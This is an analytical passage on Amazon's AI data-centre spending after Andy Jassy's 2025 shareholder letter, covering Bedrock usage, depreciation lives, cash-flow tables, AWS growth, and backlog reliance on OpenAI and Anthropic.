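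These figures don't show how the price of a token changed, because the token figure covers all of Bedrock's customers and the spending figure covers only the Fortune 500. Dividing seven by 17 gives a fall of about 59 per cent, but the price could have stayed the same if, for instance, smaller companies increased their use fastest. Even for a single group of customers, the average price would change whenever they switched between cheap and expensive models.

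The token figure may also overstate how much more work Bedrock is doing. Agents repeatedly send much of the same text, so a customer who replaces a chatbot with an agent can use many more tokens without completing many more tasks. The spending figure avoids this problem, but some of the money may have come from budgets for other AI services rather than from new AI spending. Still, an increase this large is unlikely to come only from customers switching suppliers.

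It is harder to show that lower prices caused the growth. Models improved over the same period and could do jobs that 2025 models would have failed at, so customers might have spent more even at the old prices. Quinn's remark that cost was barely a factor supports that explanation, if it is true. Jassy's comparison with AWS has the same weakness, because computing and storage became cheaper while businesses were moving online anyway.

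## How was the case for heavy spending received, and has it held up?

Even if cheaper AI leads to more spending on AI, Amazon gains only if AWS earns back what it pays for data centres and chips. Jassy argues for patience on the grounds that AWS pays for capacity before it earns from it. When demand grows quickly, AWS has to buy a larger batch of equipment before the previous batch has earned much, so free cash flow falls.

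### Why growth uses up cash

Suppose a company invests 100, 150 and 225 in three successive years. In the good case, each 100 brings in 30 a year for the next five years, or 150 in total, so every investment pays back. In the bad case, each 100 brings in only 15 a year, or 75 in total, and the company loses a quarter of its money.

| Year | Investment | Net cash, good case | Net cash, bad case |
|---|---|---|---|
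| 1 | 100 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | 150 | −120 | −135 |
| 3 | 225 | −150 | −187.5 |

Cash flow gets worse every year in both cases, so early outflows don't show whether the investments are sound. The difference between the cases becomes obvious only when investment slows. If the company stopped investing after the third year, it would receive 142.5 in the fourth year in the good case and about 71 in the bad one. If it kept raising investment by 50 per cent a year, cash flow would stay negative in both cases. Even in the good case, cash flow turns positive in the long run only if investment grows by less than about 15 per cent a year.

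In Amazon's excerpt from the April 2026 letter, Jassy says AWS typically pays for land, power, buildings and equipment 6 to 24 months before it bills customers, and that the returns look attractive "a couple years after being in service". On that timetable, something AWS paid for in April 2025 might not start earning revenue until April 2027 or show attractive returns until 2029. Late 2026 is therefore too early to judge most of the spending Jassy defended in the April 2025 letter.

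### How long do the assets last?

The good case depends on the equipment earning returns for five years. If it became obsolete after three, the company would get back only 90 for every 100 it spent.

In the April 2026 letter, Jassy raised his figure for how long data centres last from at least 15 to 20 years to more than 30. He also said that chips, servers and networking equipment last five to six years, a figure he had not given in the April 2025 letter. A building that lasts 30 years would therefore need five or six sets of equipment. Jassy doesn't say in either letter how Amazon's spending divides between buildings and the equipment inside them.

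By the time the April 2025 letter came out, Amazon had already cut its estimate of the useful life of some servers and networking equipment from six years to five, starting in January 2025. It had also decided to retire some equipment early, which cost about $920 million in the last quarter of 2024. The 2024 annual report, which the letter accompanied, attributes both decisions to the faster pace of technology, "particularly in the area of artificial intelligence and machine learning". Only a year earlier, Amazon had raised its estimate for servers from five years to six, which reduced its 2024 expenses by $3.2 billion.

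A company spreads the cost of an asset over its useful life, which is an accounting estimate. A $30,000 server adds $5,000 a year to expenses over six years, or $6,000 a year over five. The shorter lives added $1.4 billion to Amazon's depreciation in 2025, according to the *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* in its next annual report. That is small for a company of Amazon's size, but Amazon shortened the life of only some of its equipment, and by only one year.

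Amazon can still rent out old chips at a lower price, especially during a shortage, so the change does not prove that AI chips stop earning after five years. But Jassy's letter cited AI as the reason to buy more equipment without telling shareholders that AI was also making Amazon's equipment age faster.

### How people reacted in 2025

Few people other than Quinn and Del Rey responded to the letter itself. Investors, shareholders and employees mostly reacted to the strategy, which Amazon had announced earlier. In February 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, Jassy told analysts that Amazon would spend about $100 billion or more that year, with the "vast majority" going to AI.

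Before the letter, some investors already doubted that AI would need so much equipment. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that came close to the best American ones, after reporting a very low training cost for an earlier model. Nvidia's shares fell about 17 per cent in a day. Jassy does not mention DeepSeek in the letter, but his argument that cheaper AI increases total spending is a reply to this kind of doubt.

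Amazon's shares fell by about 5 per cent on the day Jassy published the letter, but this is poor evidence of what investors thought of his argument. The S&P 500 fell by about 3.5 per cent the same day because investors were worried about US tariffs, and Amazon, which sells many imported goods, was more exposed to tariffs than most companies. Its shares had risen by about 12 per cent the day before, when the US government paused some of the tariffs.

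Later that month, Wells Fargo analysts reported that AWS had paused some talks about leasing data centres, particularly outside the US. That seemed to contradict the letter's call to invest aggressively. Kevin Miller, who ran AWS's data centres, replied that this was routine capacity management and that AWS had not fundamentally changed its plans. Both accounts could be true, since a company can pause some leases while it builds more of its own sites. Amazon's later spending supports Miller's claim about AWS's plans.

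Shareholders voted on three AI-related proposals at the annual meeting on 21 May. One asked how Amazon would meet its climate commitments as AI and data centres used more energy. Another asked for an independent assessment of how well the board oversees human rights risks from AI, and the last for a report on oversight of data use in Amazon's AI products. Amazon gives these totals in its filing:

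| Proposal | Votes for | Votes against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres and climate commitments | 1,554 million | 6,173 million | 20.1% |
| Board oversight of AI | 791 million | 6,914 million | 10.3% |
| Oversight of data use in AI | 830 million | 6,857 million | 10.8% |

Other sources give different percentages because they divide by different totals. GeekWire (2025) gives 19.9 per cent for the data centre proposal, which is close to the result if the total includes abstentions. ICCR, a coalition of investors that promotes such proposals, gives 23.2 per cent because it leaves out shares held by Amazon's founders.

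None of the proposals asked Amazon to spend less, so when shareholders rejected them, they were not endorsing the spending. The data centre proposal came closest to addressing it, and GeekWire reports that Amazon tried to keep that proposal off the ballot. Its backers included former employees linked to the campaign group Amazon Employees for Climate Justice. Shareholders who disliked the strategy could have voted against Jassy as a director, but he won 99 per cent of the votes for or against him.

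By July, investors worried more about AWS losing ground than about it spending too much. On an earnings call, Morgan Stanley analyst Brian Nowak asked Jassy to rebut the view that AWS was "falling behind" in generative AI (Del Rey, 2025, *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy unleashed a meticulous 8-minute defense of AWS' standing*). AWS was growing at 18 per cent a year, compared with 34 per cent at Microsoft's Azure and 32 per cent at Google Cloud. Jassy replied that most companies had barely started to use AI, and that they would want to run it close to the data and applications they already kept on AWS.

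Jassy also pointed to AWS's size, since it is harder for a large business to grow quickly. That was only a partial defence, because Azure had about two-thirds of AWS's revenue and at those growth rates was adding roughly as much new revenue each year as AWS, perhaps slightly more.

In November 2025, more than 1,000 employees signed an open letter organised by Amazon Employees for Climate Justice. They argued that Amazon was developing AI too fast and doing too much harm to the climate, jobs and democracy. They wanted clean power for data centres, a say for employees in how Amazon uses AI, and no AI for surveillance or mass deportation. Amazon pointed to its purchases of renewable energy, its investments in nuclear power and its pledge to reach net zero carbon by 2040. Its response addressed emissions but not jobs or surveillance. The employees' objection to the speed that Jassy presents as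 a virtue would stand even if the investment made a good profit.

### What Amazon spent and earned

Amazon spent $128 billion in 2025, well above the roughly $100 billion it had planned, according to ABC News' *Amazon's 3Q results miss analysts' estimates* (2026). In February 2026 it announced a plan to spend $200 billion that year, and in July it raised the figure to $220 billion. Jassy said the main reason for the increase was the higher price of memory chips, which means much of the extra $20 billion buys no extra capacity. The total also includes spending on robots and satellites. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon spent $75.9 billion, nearly as much as in all of 2024. It expects to spend significantly more in 2027.

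Free cash flow fell, as Jassy had warned. It dropped to $11 billion in 2025 after net purchases of property and equipment rose by $50.7 billion, according to Business Chief's *Inside CEO Andy Jassy’s Letter to Shareholders*. It turned negative in 2026. In the table, the 2025 operating cash and the two later figures for purchases are calculated from the other columns.

| Twelve months to | Cash from operations | Net purchases of property and equipment | Free cash flow |
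|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $115.9bn | $77.7bn | $38.2bn |
| December 2025 | About $139bn | About $128bn | About $11bn |
| March 2026 | $148.5bn | $147.3bn | $1.2bn |
| September 2026 | $168.3bn | $210.7bn | −$42.4bn |

Between the first row and the last, cash from operations rose by 45 per cent and purchases by 171 per cent. With purchases growing that fast, free cash flow would probably be negative even if every data centre were a good investment. But Amazon has to cover the gap by drawing on its reserves or raising money, so shareholders are taking a larger risk than in April 2025. Jassy says Amazon can afford the plan.

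Revenue is better evidence that the demand was real. AWS's growth rate rose from 18 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 to 24 per cent at the end of the year, then to 28, 37 and 39 per cent in the first three quarters of 2026. In the latest quarter, Amazon reported $46.0 billion in AWS revenue, or $184 billion at an annual rate.

This largely answers Nowak's question about whether growth would pick up, though AWS was still growing more slowly than its main rival, Azure. Azure grew by 43 per cent in the quarter ending in June 2026, according to figures collected by Tunguz, an investor, while AWS grew by 37 per cent.

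AWS's operating income rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion in a year. Revenue grew more slowly, so the operating margin rose from about 35 per cent to 39 per cent. If AWS were filling its new data centres only by cutting prices, the margin would probably have fallen. But operating income can make a company look too profitable during a building boom. Amazon doesn't start deducting the cost of equipment from profit until the equipment goes into service, and then it spreads the cost over several years. Much of what Amazon bought in 2026 has therefore hardly affected profits yet.

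It is harder to say how much of the growth comes from AI. In the April 2026 letter, Jassy puts AWS's AI revenue at an annual rate of more than $15 billion, where a year earlier he had said only "multi-billion-dollar." AWS's total revenue was running at $142 billion a year at the end of 2025, so AI made up about a tenth of it. A subheading in CRN's *Amazon Q2 Earnings* puts Amazon's AI business above $25 billion by the summer. That figure may refer to Amazon's chip business, which includes general-purpose processors and had already passed $20 billion by the spring. AI can also add to AWS's other revenue, because companies that run AI on AWS need more ordinary storage and computing.

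Jassy notes that the $15 billion is nearly 260 times AWS's annual revenue rate three years after AWS launched. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison doesn't help readers judge the investment. AWS had to find its first customers in 2006, while its AI services started with millions of existing customers and far more capital. It would be fairer to compare the profit from AI with what Amazon has spent on it, but Amazon publishes neither figure.

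Investors were not reassured. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon's shares fell by 7 per cent after it published its third-quarter results on 29 October 2026, and cites worries about the company burning through cash. The spending wasn't the only cause. Total revenue, profit, advertising growth and the profit forecast for the holiday season all missed analysts' expectations, according to *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (Herrera, 2026). Alphabet, Google's parent company, had also alarmed investors the day before with weak growth and heavy spending.

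Jassy responded with a more ambitious forecast. He expects AWS to grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028, and to reach $1 trillion a year in revenue within five to ten years. Two years of 40 per cent growth would take AWS from $184 billion to about $360 billion. It would then need to grow by about 14 per cent a year to reach $1 trillion by 2036, or keep growing at 40 per cent a year to reach it by 2031.

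### How much depends on OpenAI and Anthropic?

In April 2025 Jassy asked shareholders to rely on his view of demand. A year later he wrote that Amazon was not investing "on a hunch", because customers had already committed by contract to a "substantial portion" of the AWS capacity the company was paying for in 2026.

AWS's backlog is contracted revenue that AWS has not yet earned. It was $244 billion when Amazon announced its first plan for 2026, according to CRN's *Andy Jassy On AWS’ $244B Backlog, Trainium4 And AI Chips Strategy*. Tunguz gives $364 billion for the end of March, including a small amount from outside AWS. Chen (2026) reports $496 billion for June in *AWS backlog reaches US$496 billion; Amazon to double power capacity by end-2027*. The backlog had reached $578 billion by the end of September.

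Two AI developers account for a large part of this. OpenAI has committed to spend more than $100 billion, according to the April 2026 letter. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, however much computing it uses, according to Herrera's report on its stock market prospectus. If the September backlog includes nearly all of both commitments, the two companies make up more than a third of it. The timing is consistent with this, since the backlog grew by $120 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $132 billion in the second, each a little more than one of the commitments.

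Jassy has said the backlog has "reasonable breadth" and is "not just one customer or two customers", according to *Amazon's $364 billion backlog is the bull case*. Both statements could be true even if the backlog depends heavily on two customers. Still, it grew by another $82 billion in the third quarter, when AWS signed new agreements with Meta, Nvidia, Salesforce and many others as well as OpenAI. Growth in Bedrock spending among Fortune 500 companies also suggests that demand extends well beyond AI developers.

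Amazon has invested in both companies, so it may be paying for some of its own sales. It has put about $18 billion into Anthropic and may invest up to $15 billion more. Even if Anthropic spent all $33 billion on AWS, that would cover only 30 per cent of its minimum commitment. The rest must come from Anthropic's customers or other investors. Cloud marketplaces, where companies such as Amazon sell Anthropic's models, accounted for 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Much of the money therefore comes from businesses that pay to use AI, some of which are AWS customers themselves.

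The investments also make Amazon's reported profits harder to interpret. Net income fell slightly in the third quarter of 2026, mainly because Amazon had recorded $9.5 billion in pre-tax gains on Anthropic a year earlier. Those gains came from the value of its stake, not from sales, so AWS's operating income, which excludes them, is a better guide to whether the data centres are earning money.

The larger danger is that several things could go wrong at once. Anthropic has promised its computing suppliers at least $389.9 billion in total, but a contract that requires payment regardless of use protects a supplier only if the customer can pay. If Anthropic could not, Amazon would lose revenue and much of the value of its stake, and it would have to find new users for the equipment. That would be easy during a shortage, but an AI developer is most likely to fail when demand is weak. The risk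 may be especially high for Amazon's own chips. By April 2026, Amazon had more than $225 billion in revenue commitments for Trainium, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026), and the customers Jassy named included both Anthropic and OpenAI.
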